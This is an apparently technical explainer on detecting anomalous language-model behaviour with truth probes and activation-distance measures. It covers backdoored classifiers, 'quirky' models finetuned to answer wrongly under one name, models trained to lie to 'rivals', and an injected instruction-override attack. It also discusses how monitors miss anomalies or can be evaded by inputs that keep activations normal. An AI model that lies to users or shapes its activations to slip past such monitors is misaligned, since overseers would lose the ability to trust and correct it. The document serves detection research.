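# Probe-Based and Disagreement-Based Detectors for Anomalous Model Behavior

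## What a probe is and how it can flag unusual model behavior

A probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal activations as input and returns a score for some property, such as whether the statement the network is processing is true. The probe does not change how the network runs. AI safety researchers have tried using probes to flag unusual behavior. They fit a probe on inputs where they trust the model's behavior, then look for later inputs where the score leaves its usual range or contradicts the model's answer.

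These alarms are one approach to the wider problem of mechanistic anomaly detection, where the goal is to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual internal reasons, even if the outputs look acceptable.

### Acceptable answers for unusual reasons

Checking a model's answer does not show how the model arrived at it. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) give the example of an image classifier with a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker has trained into it. The classifier may output the same label, "airplane", either because the picture has the features of an airplane or because a small checkerboard pattern triggers the backdoor.

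Paul Christiano described the general problem in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2022. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means finding out what a model knows when its output may not reveal it. Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and a machine learning system that predicts very well what the cameras will show over the next hour. Normally, the picture stays the same from one frame to the next because the diamond is still there. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for an identical-looking fake between two frames. A good predictor will correctly predict that the picture stays the same, but the usual explanation no longer holds. Christiano proposes finding the normal reason for the prediction on a set of cases without tampering, then testing whether that reason still applies in each new case.

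Christiano wants to detect when a model handles an input in a strange way, whereas ordinary outlier detection looks for strange inputs. A model can process a bizarre input normally or an innocuous one abnormally. In the formal version, *f* maps an input to some property of the model's output, such as whether the model predicts that the diamond will look safe. For a new input *x*\*, the task is to determine how much of the difference between *f*(*x*\*) and the average of *f* on the training set comes from the reasons that normally make *f* vary.

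There is no agreed definition of a "reason" in this sense. In a 2024 LessWrong post, Erik Jenner and collaborators call finding one arguably the biggest part of the problem. They describe what experimenters can work with in the meantime: a model, a set of trusted inputs on which its behavior is assumed to be normal, and a stream of untrusted inputs to sort into normal and anomalous. During training, experimenters have no labels marking untrusted inputs as anomalous. With such labels, the task would be ordinary supervised learning.

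Practical methods therefore replace "reason" with a measurable internal quantity. They record its values on the trusted set and check whether a new input gives a value that fits. The trusted set is the detector's only definition of "normal", so a harmless input of a kind missing from that set can also trigger the detector.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. In a transformer, the standard design, each token has a vector called the residual stream, which every layer adds to. Mistral 7B, used in several of the experiments below, has 32 layers, and its residual stream vector has 4,096 entries.

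A linear probe turns one such vector into one number. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe the standard form as a logistic regression on the residual stream at a single layer and token:

*s* = **w** · **h** + *b*

Here **h** is the activation vector, **w** is a weight vector of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The dot product multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. Geometrically, **w** is a direction in activation space, and the score *s* measures how far the activations lie along it.

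In logistic regression, *s* is the log-odds of the property, and *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*s*) converts it to a probability. An *s* of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, +2 gives about 0.88, and −2 gives about 0.12. To fit a truth probe, a researcher runs the model on statements with known truth values, stores the activations, and searches for the **w** and *b* that best predict the truth values. A cruder method sets **w** to the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones.

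A probe can take its measurement at different points in the text. Many experiments use the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe that averages its score over all tokens. Other experiments use contrast pairs, two copies of a prompt that differ only in the answer added at the end, such as "true" or "false".

The technique goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They attached a classifier to every layer of image recognition networks and made sure that the measurements never influenced the network. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points at once, but unlike a thermometer, a probe has thousands of weights fitted to the thing it measures. A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of activations separates the examples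 at that layer, though the network may not use that direction to compute its output.

### Measuring how unusual a reading is

A detector needs a rule for comparing a new probe reading with the trusted ones. With a single probe, the rule could be to check whether the new reading falls between the lowest and highest trusted values. Most experiments have many readings per input, often one from each layer, so the rule has to cover the combination of readings as well as each value.

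Mahalanobis distance handles this by measuring distance from the trusted mean in units that depend on how the trusted data vary:

*D*(**x**) = √[(**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)]

where **μ** is the mean of the trusted data and **Σ** their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each quantity and how each pair varies together. Take two layers whose readings both have mean 0 and variance 1 on the trusted set, with a correlation of 0.9, so that they nearly always rise and fall together. The pair (2, 2) has a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.1. The pair (2, −2) lies just as far from the mean on a ruler, and each of its values is just as ordinary taken alone, but its distance is about 8.9. The two layers disagree, and on trusted inputs they almost never do.

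Measuring distance from a single mean can mislead, though. On true-or-false questions, a good truth probe gives two groups of readings, say around +4 and −4, with a mean near 0. A new reading of 0 then has a Mahalanobis distance near zero, even though no trusted reading was close to it. The local outlier factor (LOF), which Markus Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, avoids this problem. It uses the distances to a new point's nearest neighbors to estimate how densely trusted points lie around it, then compares that density with the density around each neighbor. A value near 1 means the densities are similar. The reading of 0 would get a much higher value because trusted points are much sparser around it than around its neighbors.

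Both rules produce scores, and the usual measure of their quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random scores give 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score normal inputs higher than anomalous ones. Researchers can compute AUROC without setting an alarm threshold, but anyone who deploys a detector has to choose one.

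Detectors also differ in what data they may use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) distinguishes online from offline detection. An online detector learns only from trusted data and must score each new input as it arrives. In the offline setting, the researcher also has the test inputs as a batch and knows which inputs are trusted, but not which of the untrusted ones are anomalous. One can then look for directions in which the test inputs vary much more than the trusted ones, which is impossible with a single new input.

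A high-stakes deployment needs online detection because the first anomaly may already do the damage. Offline detection suits settings where a developer can collect incidents and improve the detector over time. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of this work, adds that offline detection may be easier if a model has only a few ways of going wrong, because a batch will then contain many examples of each. That advantage may disappear if every anomaly is of a new kind.

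### Quirky language models

To test such probes, researchers need a model that has two ways of answering and a record of which one it used. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They made 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers and used them to finetune, or further train, existing language models. The training answer was correct when the prompt named Alice and followed a simple, fallible rule when it named Bob.

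| Dataset | Question | Bob's rule | What makes a question hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Is this city the capital of its region? | Is it the region's most populous city? | Small city |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | Is its longitude greater than 0? | Small city |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? | Small city |
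| SciQ | Is this the right answer to a science question? | Does the answer appear in the accompanying text? | Reference models do badly |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of positive words? | Reference models do badly |
| NLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the second sentence contain a negation word? | Reference models do badly |
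| Authors | Did this person write this book? | Is the author's first name right? | Few reader ratings |
| Five kinds of arithmetic | Is this result correct? | Is it the correct result with the first digit raised by one? | Large numbers |

Bob's rules are designed to resemble mistakes that a careless person might make, and to often give the right answer. For example, the largest city in a region is often its capital. Reversing the correct answers, or mixing random errors into them, would be a poor way to imitate a model with a systematic misconception.

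Mallen and colleagues finetuned eight base models (six sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plus Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B) separately on each dataset, producing 96 quirky models. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, to disturb each model's existing knowledge as little as possible. Each finetuned model contains both behaviors, and the name in the prompt determines which one appears.

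They then ranked the questions in each dataset by difficulty and called the easiest quarter "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard". The detector learns what is normal from Alice's easy questions alone, and at test time it has to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. This setup resembles a problem that supervisors of very capable systems would face. People can verify the model's answers to easy questions, so those can serve as a trusted set, but the detector is most needed on questions too hard for people to check. The test uses hard questions from both personas because, if the normal cases were easy, a detector could score well by reacting only to difficulty.

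Even with a perfect AUROC, a detector can raise false alarms because of this shift. Suppose every hard question gets a higher anomaly score than every easy one, and Bob's hard questions all score higher than Alice's. The AUROC between Alice's and Bob's hard questions is then 1, but an alarm threshold just above the scores of the trusted easy questions would flag every hard question, including Alice's. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be difficult in this situation.

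In the Population dataset, the easiest questions are about the largest cities, all of which have more than 30,000 people. The easiest quarter therefore contains only true answers, so the original anomaly detection results do not include this dataset. A more general weakness is that a detector could in principle succeed on the first version of the datasets just by picking up a trace of the word "Bob" in the activations. Johnston and colleagues therefore made a harder version with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. Their trusted set uses four of the Alice-like names, and the test set uses the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names.

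### Two kinds of alarm

A probe fitted on trusted data can raise an alarm in two ways, and they depend on different assumptions.

An **out-of-range flag** marks an input whose probe readings are unusual compared with those on the trusted set. To compute one, Mallen and colleagues fit a probe at every layer on Alice's easy questions, combine the log-odds from all layers into one vector per question, and flag a question when its vector's Mahalanobis distance from the trusted mean exceeds a threshold. The calculation doesn't use the model's answer, and the probe can be wrong about the truth as long as its readings shift when the model's internal processing does.

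A **probe-output conflict** occurs when the reading implies a different answer from the one the model gives: *s* is above 0 and the model answers "false", or *s* is below 0 and it answers "true". A cautious user can ignore readings close to 0. The reading itself may be typical. For example, a reading of −4 is ordinary for a false statement and signals a conflict only if the model answers "true".

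A conflict between a probe and a model's answer is informative only if the probe carries information that the answer lacks. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a test of this on the half of the questions where each model was most confident. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, probes ranked true and false items better than the models' own confidence did, with median gains in AUROC of 0.18 and 0.30 for two types of probe. This is encouraging for conflict alarms because the output gives the least warning when a model is confidently wrong. But it is partly an assumption that a "truth probe" tracks truth. Jayabahu (2026) points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that if a model answers truthfully on all the inputs used for fitting, the true answer and the answer the task prescribes are the same label. The fit alone then cannot show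 which one the probe tracks. A probe that followed the model's own answer everywhere would never conflict with it. Experiments are therefore needed to show how well truth probes work when a model gives wrong answers.

Activation-distribution methods apply Mahalanobis distance, LOF or a similar rule directly to the activations, without a probe. They differ from probe-based methods mostly in how much information they keep. For Mistral 7B, one probe per layer reduces each input to 32 numbers, while the residual stream at a single token position holds 32 × 4,096 = 131,072. A probe's reading does not change when the activations move at right angles to **w**. This helps when the change concerns topic or phrasing, but the probe misses the anomaly if that change was its only trace. All of these methods are vulnerable to an attacker who crafts inputs that produce harmful behavior while keeping the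 activations within their normal patterns, a weakness that Lyons Keenan and colleagues stress.

A single addition problem is enough to distinguish the two alarms. The correct answer to 25 + 13 is 38. Bob's rule accepts only an answer whose first digit is one too high, which here is 48. Suppose the prompt names Bob, the model follows his rule, and the truth probe is accurate.

| Statement in the prompt | Model's answer, as Bob | Truth probe | Conflict? |
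|---|---|---|---|
| 25 + 13 = 38 | False | True | Yes |
| 25 + 13 = 48 | True | False | Yes |
| 25 + 13 = 51 | False | False | No |

On "25 + 13 = 48", the model accepts a wrong sum while the probe's reading is on the false side, so the conflict alarm goes off. On "25 + 13 = 51", the model's answer and the probe's reading are both false, so the alarm does not go off. The answer is correct, but the model still used Bob's rule. It rejected 51 because 51 is not 48, when the proper reason is that 51 is not 38. (The dataset's own wrong sums differ by at most one digit from the correct result or from Bob's, so 41 would be a more typical entry than 51, but the logic is the same.) Someone who reads only the answers would see no cause for concern here, but would be wrong to trust the model on the next sum.

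Only an out-of-range flag could catch this case, and only if Bob's way of answering changes the readings. Suppose a false sum on Alice's easy questions gives readings near −4 in both the middle and late layers. If the same kind of sum under Bob's name gave −4 in the middle layers and −1 in the late ones, every layer would still indicate "false", but the trusted set would not contain that combination. If Bob's readings matched Alice's at every layer, this flag would also miss the case. EleutherAI and Johnston et al. therefore report separate AUROCs for the questions on which Alice and Bob agree and those on which they differ.

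## Comparing probe readings with their range on trusted inputs

Mallen and colleagues tested their out-of-range flag on the quirky models. They combined the log-odds from one probe per layer into a vector and scored it by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the vectors from trusted inputs. This distance uses the trusted vectors' mean and covariance matrix, and calculating those amounts to fitting a Gaussian, or multidimensional bell curve, to the vectors.

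EleutherAI later described the probes as trained to predict the model's own output. On Alice's easy questions, that output is nearly always correct, so using it instead of the correct answer changes few labels. Once the probes are fitted, the detector doesn't use the model's answer.

Log-odds work better than probabilities for this comparison because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 are almost equal, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2. Using log-odds therefore makes an unusually confident reading at one layer easier to detect.

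Oddly, this detector works only if some of its truth probes respond to something besides truth. If every probe tracked only the truth, a true statement would give the same readings under Bob's name as under Alice's, and the detector would find nothing. The next section covers whether the probes do track the truth when the model answers falsely.

### A worked example with two layers

The earlier pair of layers, whose trusted readings had variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, shows why Mahalanobis distance reacts so strongly to disagreement between layers. Let *a* and *b* be the amounts by which a new question's two readings differ from their trusted means. With a correlation of ρ, the Mahalanobis formula reduces to

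*D*² = (*a*² − 2ρ*ab* + *b*²) / (1 − ρ²)

If both readings are one unit above the mean, *D*² = 0.2/0.19, and *D* is about 1.03. If one reading is one unit above the mean and the other is one unit below, *D*² = 3.8/0.19 = 20, and *D* is about 4.47. If the trusted readings follow a Gaussian, 59% of trusted questions lie farther out than the first point, but only about one in 22,000 lies farther out than the second.

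Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, use another form of the formula that makes the reason easier to see. Any covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the data vary without correlation. If λᵢ is the variance of the trusted data along direction *i*, and *y*ᵢ is how far the new point lies from the mean along it, then

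*D*² = Σ *y*ᵢ² / λᵢ

The example has two such directions. The trusted variance is 1.9 along the direction in which both readings rise together, and 0.1 along the direction in which one rises while the other falls. Both points above have moved the same distance, with *y*² = 2, but dividing by 0.1 gives a result 19 times as large as dividing by 1.9.

A question whose readings are three units above the mean in both layers gets a distance of 3.08. That is less than the 4.47 for a question with one reading a unit above the mean and the other a unit below, although each of the first question's readings is much more unusual on its own.

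This sensitivity can cause false alarms, because the detector has to estimate those small variances from data. A covariance matrix for 32 layers has 528 distinct entries. If the trusted set is small, some combination of layers may vary very little by chance, and the detector will then flag ordinary variation in that combination as an anomaly.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026) describe a related detector without probes in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. The detector measures how unusual the change in activations is from each layer to the next, which gives one score per layer, then computes a Mahalanobis distance over the 28 to 48 layer scores. The researchers had 200 clean examples, too few for a stable covariance matrix of that size, so they used Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which blends the measured matrix with one that has equal variances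 and no correlations.

In the two-layer example, blending in 10% of the plain matrix raises the variance of the disagreement direction from 0.1 to 0.19. The score of the split point drops from 4.47 to 3.24, while the score of the point with both readings one unit up rises only from 1.03 to 1.05. The detector becomes less sensitive to disagreement, but it is also less likely to treat a chance pattern in the sample as a rule.

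### Results on the quirky models

Mallen and colleagues tried several types of probe. Depending on the type, the AUROC for separating Bob's hard questions from Alice's averaged between 0.90 and 0.95 across the datasets.

The AUROC was near 1 on most datasets and lower on Capitals, SciQ and Authors, where the models had barely learned to behave differently for the two names. EleutherAI reports an average AUROC close to 0.99 on the datasets where the models became strongly quirky. The lower scores are weak evidence against the detector because there is hardly any anomaly to find if naming Bob hardly changes how a model answers. EleutherAI had the same problem with Capitals and Authors in later experiments, where the models began to overfit before they had learned to treat Bob-like names differently.

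The averages leave out Population, because a probe fitted only on true answers has no way to learn what distinguishes them from false ones.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), an earlier paper co-written by Nora Belrose of the quirky-model work, had already tracked how a model's predictions change from layer to layer. A tuned lens uses a small trained map at each layer to convert that layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. The experimenters gave Pythia 12B nine multiple-choice tasks and inserted an attack in some prompts, a message telling the model to ignore its instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They recorded the log-probability of each possible answer at every layer, joined these into a vector, and fitted outlier detectors on normal prompts only.

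With the local outlier factor, this method reached an AUROC of about 1 on five tasks and between 0.64 and 0.81 on the other four. The experimenters compared it with a variant of Mahalanobis distance applied to the full activations of one middle layer. The two methods tied on six tasks. The activation distance was better on two, including MC-TACO, a temporal reasoning task (1.00 against 0.68), and worse on one, ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions (0.57 against 0.81). Using a small summary of every layer was therefore not clearly better than using one layer's full activations. The experimenters suspected that combining the two methods would work better than either alone.

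### Did the probes pick up the name?

A detector could do well on the original quirky datasets just by recognizing the name in the prompt. The probe detector can also use this shortcut, even though it doesn't take the text as input and its probes were trained to predict answers.

If replacing "Alice" with "Bob" changes the activations at some layer by a vector **δ**, the probe reading at that layer changes by **w** · **δ**. Every prompt used for fitting named Alice, so nothing in the fitting pushed this product toward zero. It will generally be nonzero and differ between layers. Even changes too small to alter any probe's verdict can matter. In the two-layer example, an offset of +0.5 in one layer and −0.5 in the other produces a distance of 2.24 by itself, which is larger than the distance of about 92% of trusted questions. The detector could then separate Bob from Alice without detecting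 anything about how the model arrives at its answers.

The results by dataset are only weak evidence against this explanation. The same two names appear in Capitals, SciQ and Authors, so a detector that only recognized names should have done as well there as anywhere else. But a model that answers differently for Bob has to carry some effect of the name forward to the token where it gives its answer, while a model that has learned to ignore the name does not. The name may therefore be easiest to read in the models that learned two behaviors, so the pattern across datasets cannot show which explanation is right. The questions on which Alice and Bob agree cannot show this either, because the name is in those prompts too.

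Changing the name without changing the behavior would separate them. Johnston and colleagues report that activation probes could pick up the name in the original task. When EleutherAI varied the names, the two-step detector did significantly worse (described in the section on probe shift).

In the quirky models, the name causes the unusual behavior, so recognizing the name is a legitimate way to detect it. But success there is a poor reason to trust the detector elsewhere, because realistic triggers are likely to be much subtler than a fixed word. A detector that has learned "not Alice" would also flag a harmless prompt that named Carol, even if the model answered it normally, because it detects strange inputs rather than the strange processing it was meant to find.

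### One Gaussian for true and false answers

Another weakness is that the detector fits a single Gaussian to all the trusted vectors, true and false together. With one probe, a reading midway between the two groups then looks normal. As a simple two-layer example, suppose true statements give readings around (4, 4) and false statements give readings around (−4, −4), with independent noise of variance 1 in each layer. If half of the trusted statements are true, the overall mean is (0, 0) and the variance in each layer is 17. The correlation between the layers is 0.94, entirely because both readings change sign together between true and false statements.

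An alternative is to give each group its own mean. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a safety filter for software built on language models, uses one mean for safe inputs and one for unsafe inputs, with a shared covariance matrix. It scores each input by its distance to the nearer mean. The table applies both rules to the toy example, with "true" and "false" as the two groups.

| Readings in the two layers | Distance with one mean | Distance from the nearer of two means |
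|---|---|---|
| (4, 4): an ordinary true statement | 0.98 | 0 |
| (4, 0): one layer undecided | 2.87 | 4.00 |
| (4, −4): the layers contradict each other | 5.66 | 8.00 |
| (0, 0): both layers undecided | 0 | 5.66 |

With one mean, the detector still detects disagreement between layers, but it fails when all the readings shrink toward zero together. This might happen if Bob's rule left the model with no clear representation of the right answer.

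Some evidence suggests that using a single Gaussian does little harm in practice. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested the distance with one mean per class and with one mean for everything, on a classifier trained on photographs of ten kinds of object, with pictures of house numbers as the anomalies. Both versions gave an AUROC of 0.939. To find out why, they split the classifier's 512 features into directions of high and low variance. The nine directions with the most variance were enough to classify the photographs with 94.1% accuracy, but with one mean per class they gave an AUROC of only 0.881. The remaining 503 directions were nearly useless for classification, at 20.5% accuracy, but gave an AUROC of 0.941. The distance detected anomalies through information that the classifier hardly needed, so it made little difference how well the Gaussian described the classes.

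That explanation only partly applies to truth probes. A probe keeps the direction that best separates true from false and discards nearly everything else before the detector computes any distance. The remaining low-variance directions are the differences between layers, and a single Gaussian still works for those. The AUROCs near 1 suggest that Bob's questions usually did disturb those differences, whether because of his rule or his name. If the readings faded uniformly across layers, the differences might change little and the detector could miss it.

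Separate means also require trusted examples of both answers. If every trusted statement in the toy example were true, the mean would be at (4, 4), and an honest "false" at (−4, −4) would be 11.3 away from it. In the version of SciQ that Johnston and colleagues used, over 99% of the easy statements are true and over 99% of the hard test statements are false. Almost every test statement is therefore far from the trusted data for a reason unrelated to Bob, and any effect of his rule has to be detected among distances that are already large.

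### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

Even with an average AUROC of 0.95, a detector can miss many anomalies if its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. If the anomaly scores of Alice's and Bob's hard questions follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 means that the centers are 2.33 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 5% of Alice's questions would then catch about three quarters of Bob's, and one that flags 1% would catch half.

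Real anomalies may be rarer than Bob's questions are in the quirky test sets. If 100 out of 100,000 questions are anomalous, the 1% threshold catches 50 of them and raises 999 false alarms, or about 20 for each anomaly it finds. This might be acceptable if an alarm only sends the answer to a second, slower check, but it would be hard to accept if an alarm stopped the model from answering.

These figures assume that someone can set the threshold using Alice's hard questions, but in practice people could check only the easy ones. If honest answers to hard questions score one standard deviation higher than honest answers to easy ones, a threshold that flags 1% of the easy questions would flag about 9% of the hard ones.

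EleutherAI found signs that question difficulty shifts the activations of Mistral 7B. For the Population dataset, the direction in which the layer 16 activations varied most separated Bob's questions from Alice's. The direction with the next most variance largely separated Alice's hard questions from the trusted easy ones. Difficulty in this dataset depends on the size of the city, so the model may simply be representing population. Questions about a small town and a metropolis would then produce different activations even when the model answers both honestly. A truth probe could filter out this difference only if city size doesn't affect activations along the probe's direction.

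Min and colleagues set a threshold in advance, and their results suggest how far the false-positive rate can stray from its target. They scored each of their 200 clean examples after refitting the covariance matrix without it, because a point looks closer to the mean than it should if it helped determine the fit. They then chose the threshold that would flag 10% of clean inputs. On new clean inputs, the detector flagged between 12.5% and 15.7% in the tests with backdoors, and between 13% and 22% in the tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The rates exceeded 10% even though these tests did not deliberately move from easy to hard questions. The calibration examples also had to come from the right domain. A general set of instructions did not work as a baseline for email or for questions about code.

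Detectors can look much worse when results are reported at a fixed threshold than when they are reported as AUROC. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) measures recall, the share of misaligned cases that a monitor flags. The monitors start from a guard model, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Adding a Mahalanobis detector on the guard model's activations and a detector for text to which a language model assigns low probability raised average recall by 7 percentage points. The Mahalanobis detector helped most on datasets whose activations lay far from the line between typical safe and typical unsafe examples, where a classifier trained on that distinction has the least information to use. On some test sets, including insecure code and deception in function calls, no combination of methods reached 20% recall.

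## Truth probes on models trained to give wrong answers

A conflict alarm, unlike an out-of-range flag, needs a probe that still tracks the truth when the model answers incorrectly. Nobody can check this on the trusted set, because the model's answers there are correct.

### One set of labels for two targets

Mallen and colleagues note that a probe fitted on Alice's easy questions could track either the correct answer or the model's output, because the two are the same there. Only Bob's questions where his rule gives the wrong answer can show which one the probe tracks. When scored against the truth on those questions, a perfect truth probe has an AUROC of 1, and a probe that copies the output has an AUROC of 0.

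Jayabahu states the ambiguity exactly. If the answer a task prescribes is always the opposite of the truth on some set of inputs, then for any probe

AUROC against the truth + AUROC against the prescribed answer = 1

because swapping the two labels turns every correctly ranked pair into a wrongly ranked one. An AUROC of 0.01 against the truth therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost the truth. The same probe has an AUROC of 0.99 against the prescribed answer.

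Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train the language model Gemma-2-9B on a simple game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model earned rewards for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals, and it ended up lying to rivals every time. A final-layer probe fitted on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

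The true bit was still readable, but the probe fitted on ally conversations had found a direction that pointed the wrong way for rivals. A detector that has only trusted data can't be fitted on both kinds of conversation, because that requires labeled examples of lying. The mixed fit also used about twice as many examples. Since the prompt states the bit, the probe may have read a copy stored from the prompt rather than something the model had worked out.

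A probe can be highly accurate on trusted inputs and still fail on untrusted ones. In another experiment, Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to lie to rivals, using many wordings of the instruction. For one wording, a probe fitted under that wording and a probe fitted under a reference wording were both 100% accurate on held-out ally conversations. On rival conversations, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the reference probe had an AUROC of 0.986.

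### Seven kinds of probe

Mallen and colleagues compared seven kinds of linear probe on the quirky models, fitting each one separately at every layer. Three use the activations at the last token of the prompt: logistic regression, difference in means (the average activation on true examples minus the average on false ones) and linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts that difference for how the activations vary and correlate within each group.

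The other four use contrast pairs. Two are again logistic regression and difference in means, applied to the pair's two activation vectors joined end to end. The other two, contrast-consistent search (CCS) and contrastive representation clustering (CRC), come from Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) and find a direction without labels.

CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Let *p*⁺ be the probe's probability for the version ending in "true" and *p*⁻ its probability for the version ending in "false". CCS searches for weights that minimize the average of

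(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe that always returns 0.5, which would be consistent but useless. The pair 0.9 and 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01, the pair 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.25, and the pair 0.9 and 0.9 gives 1.45.

CRC takes the difference between the two activation vectors for each question and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. If truth is a major source of variation, the differences should point one way for true statements and the opposite way for false ones.

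Both methods could easily arrive at a probe that detects only whether the last word is "true" or "false", since such a probe would be perfectly consistent and confident. To prevent this, the experimenters first removed all linear information about that word from the activations. Neither method determines which end of its direction means "true". The experimenters used labeled questions to decide, so the complete procedure still needs a few labels.

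### From Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones

In the main experiment, Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They measured success as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All three quantities are AUROCs against the correct answers. The floor comes from a final-layer probe trained to predict Bob's answers under Bob's name, which serves as a proxy for the model's untruthful output. The ceiling comes from a final-layer probe trained to predict the correct answers under Alice's name. A probe would recover about 0% of the gap if it only copied Bob's answers, and 100% if its AUROC under Bob's name matched the ceiling probe's AUROC under Alice's name.

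The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, had an AUROC of 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. It recovered 89% when the experimenters fitted and tested it on questions of all difficulties, so that only the name changed.

| Probe | Gap recovered, Alice's easy to Bob's hard | Gap recovered, Alice to Bob without the difficulty shift |
|---|---|---|
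| Logistic regression | 68% | 81% |
| Difference in means | 69% | 76% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 60% | 73% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% | 89% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 72% | 85% |
| CCS | 54% | 66% |
| CRC | 54% | 66% |

The results behind these averages vary widely by dataset. In the harder test, logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 92% of the gap on Hemisphere and Sentiment, but only 49% on subtraction and 40% on SciQ. On Capitals, one of the datasets where the models barely learned to treat the two names differently, the figure was −103%. The floor there is 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, so an AUROC just 0.04 below the floor gives a figure near −100%.

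The probes missed some information that the models still had. A probe fitted to the correct answers under Bob's name recovered 98% of the gap, even at the final layer. As in Jayabahu's game, the truth was almost fully readable, but it was hard to find the right direction without labeled examples of the model being wrong.

CCS and CRC need no labels to find a direction, so they can be fitted on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. Fitting them this way lowered CCS from 54% to 15% and CRC from 54% to 36%.

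CCS and CRC do have an advantage for a conflict alarm. They rarely found a direction that copied the output, and their performance on Alice's easy questions predicted their performance on Bob's hard ones well. For supervised probes, a high score on the easy questions was a much weaker predictor of transfer. A user who can check only the easy questions might reasonably prefer a weaker probe whose failures are visible there.

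### Why the layer matters

Logistic regression probes in the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth on Bob's questions, but probes in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. This is plausibly because the last layers prepare the next word, so their activations contain a strong signal for the answer the model is about to give. On Alice's questions, that signal predicts the labels perfectly. The middle layers may represent the fact before the model's answer is determined.

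In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) propose a similar account of models that follow instructions to lie. They could predict a model's "True" or "False" answer from its activations under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions, most accurately around layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. They infer that the factual signal remains and that a late change in word choice produces the lie. However, they fitted a separate probe for each instruction. If a model reliably gives the wrong answer, a truth probe with its sign reversed predicts that answer, so good accuracy under each instruction doesn't show that one fixed direction tracks truth under all of them.

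The late signal also extends beyond the single direction for the answer word. In a version of the game where the model answers with the bit itself, Jayabahu removed the direction that the output layer uses to distinguish the two possible answers, then refitted the probe. The probe's AUROC on the reward-trained Gemma model stayed at 0.000.

Mallen and colleagues choose a layer with a rule they call the Earliest Informative Layer. It selects the first layer ℓ for which

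AUROC(ℓ) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

with every AUROC measured on held-out questions of the kind used for fitting. If the best layer reaches 0.98, for example, the rule picks the first layer that reaches 0.956. It needs only trusted data, and it stops before the late layers unless the property becomes readable only there.

Choosing too early a layer can also make a probe fail on negated sentences. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) fitted probes to sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes were nearly perfect from layer 4. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs near 0, and the problem disappeared only in the middle layers. With a trusted set of plain affirmative sentences, the Earliest Informative Layer rule could therefore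 choose a layer where the probe nearly always scores false negated sentences as more likely to be true than true ones. Including negated sentences in the trusted set would expose the error.

### Random directions and varied prompts

Some of the apparent success could come from choosing the sign of a direction, since any direction with an AUROC below 0.5 becomes better than chance when reversed. Mallen and colleagues checked this by choosing the signs of ten million random directions on Alice's easy questions and testing them on Bob's hard ones. Directions that separated the answers reasonably well were fairly common, and some tracked the truth while others tracked Bob's answers. A moderate AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a method has found something specific.

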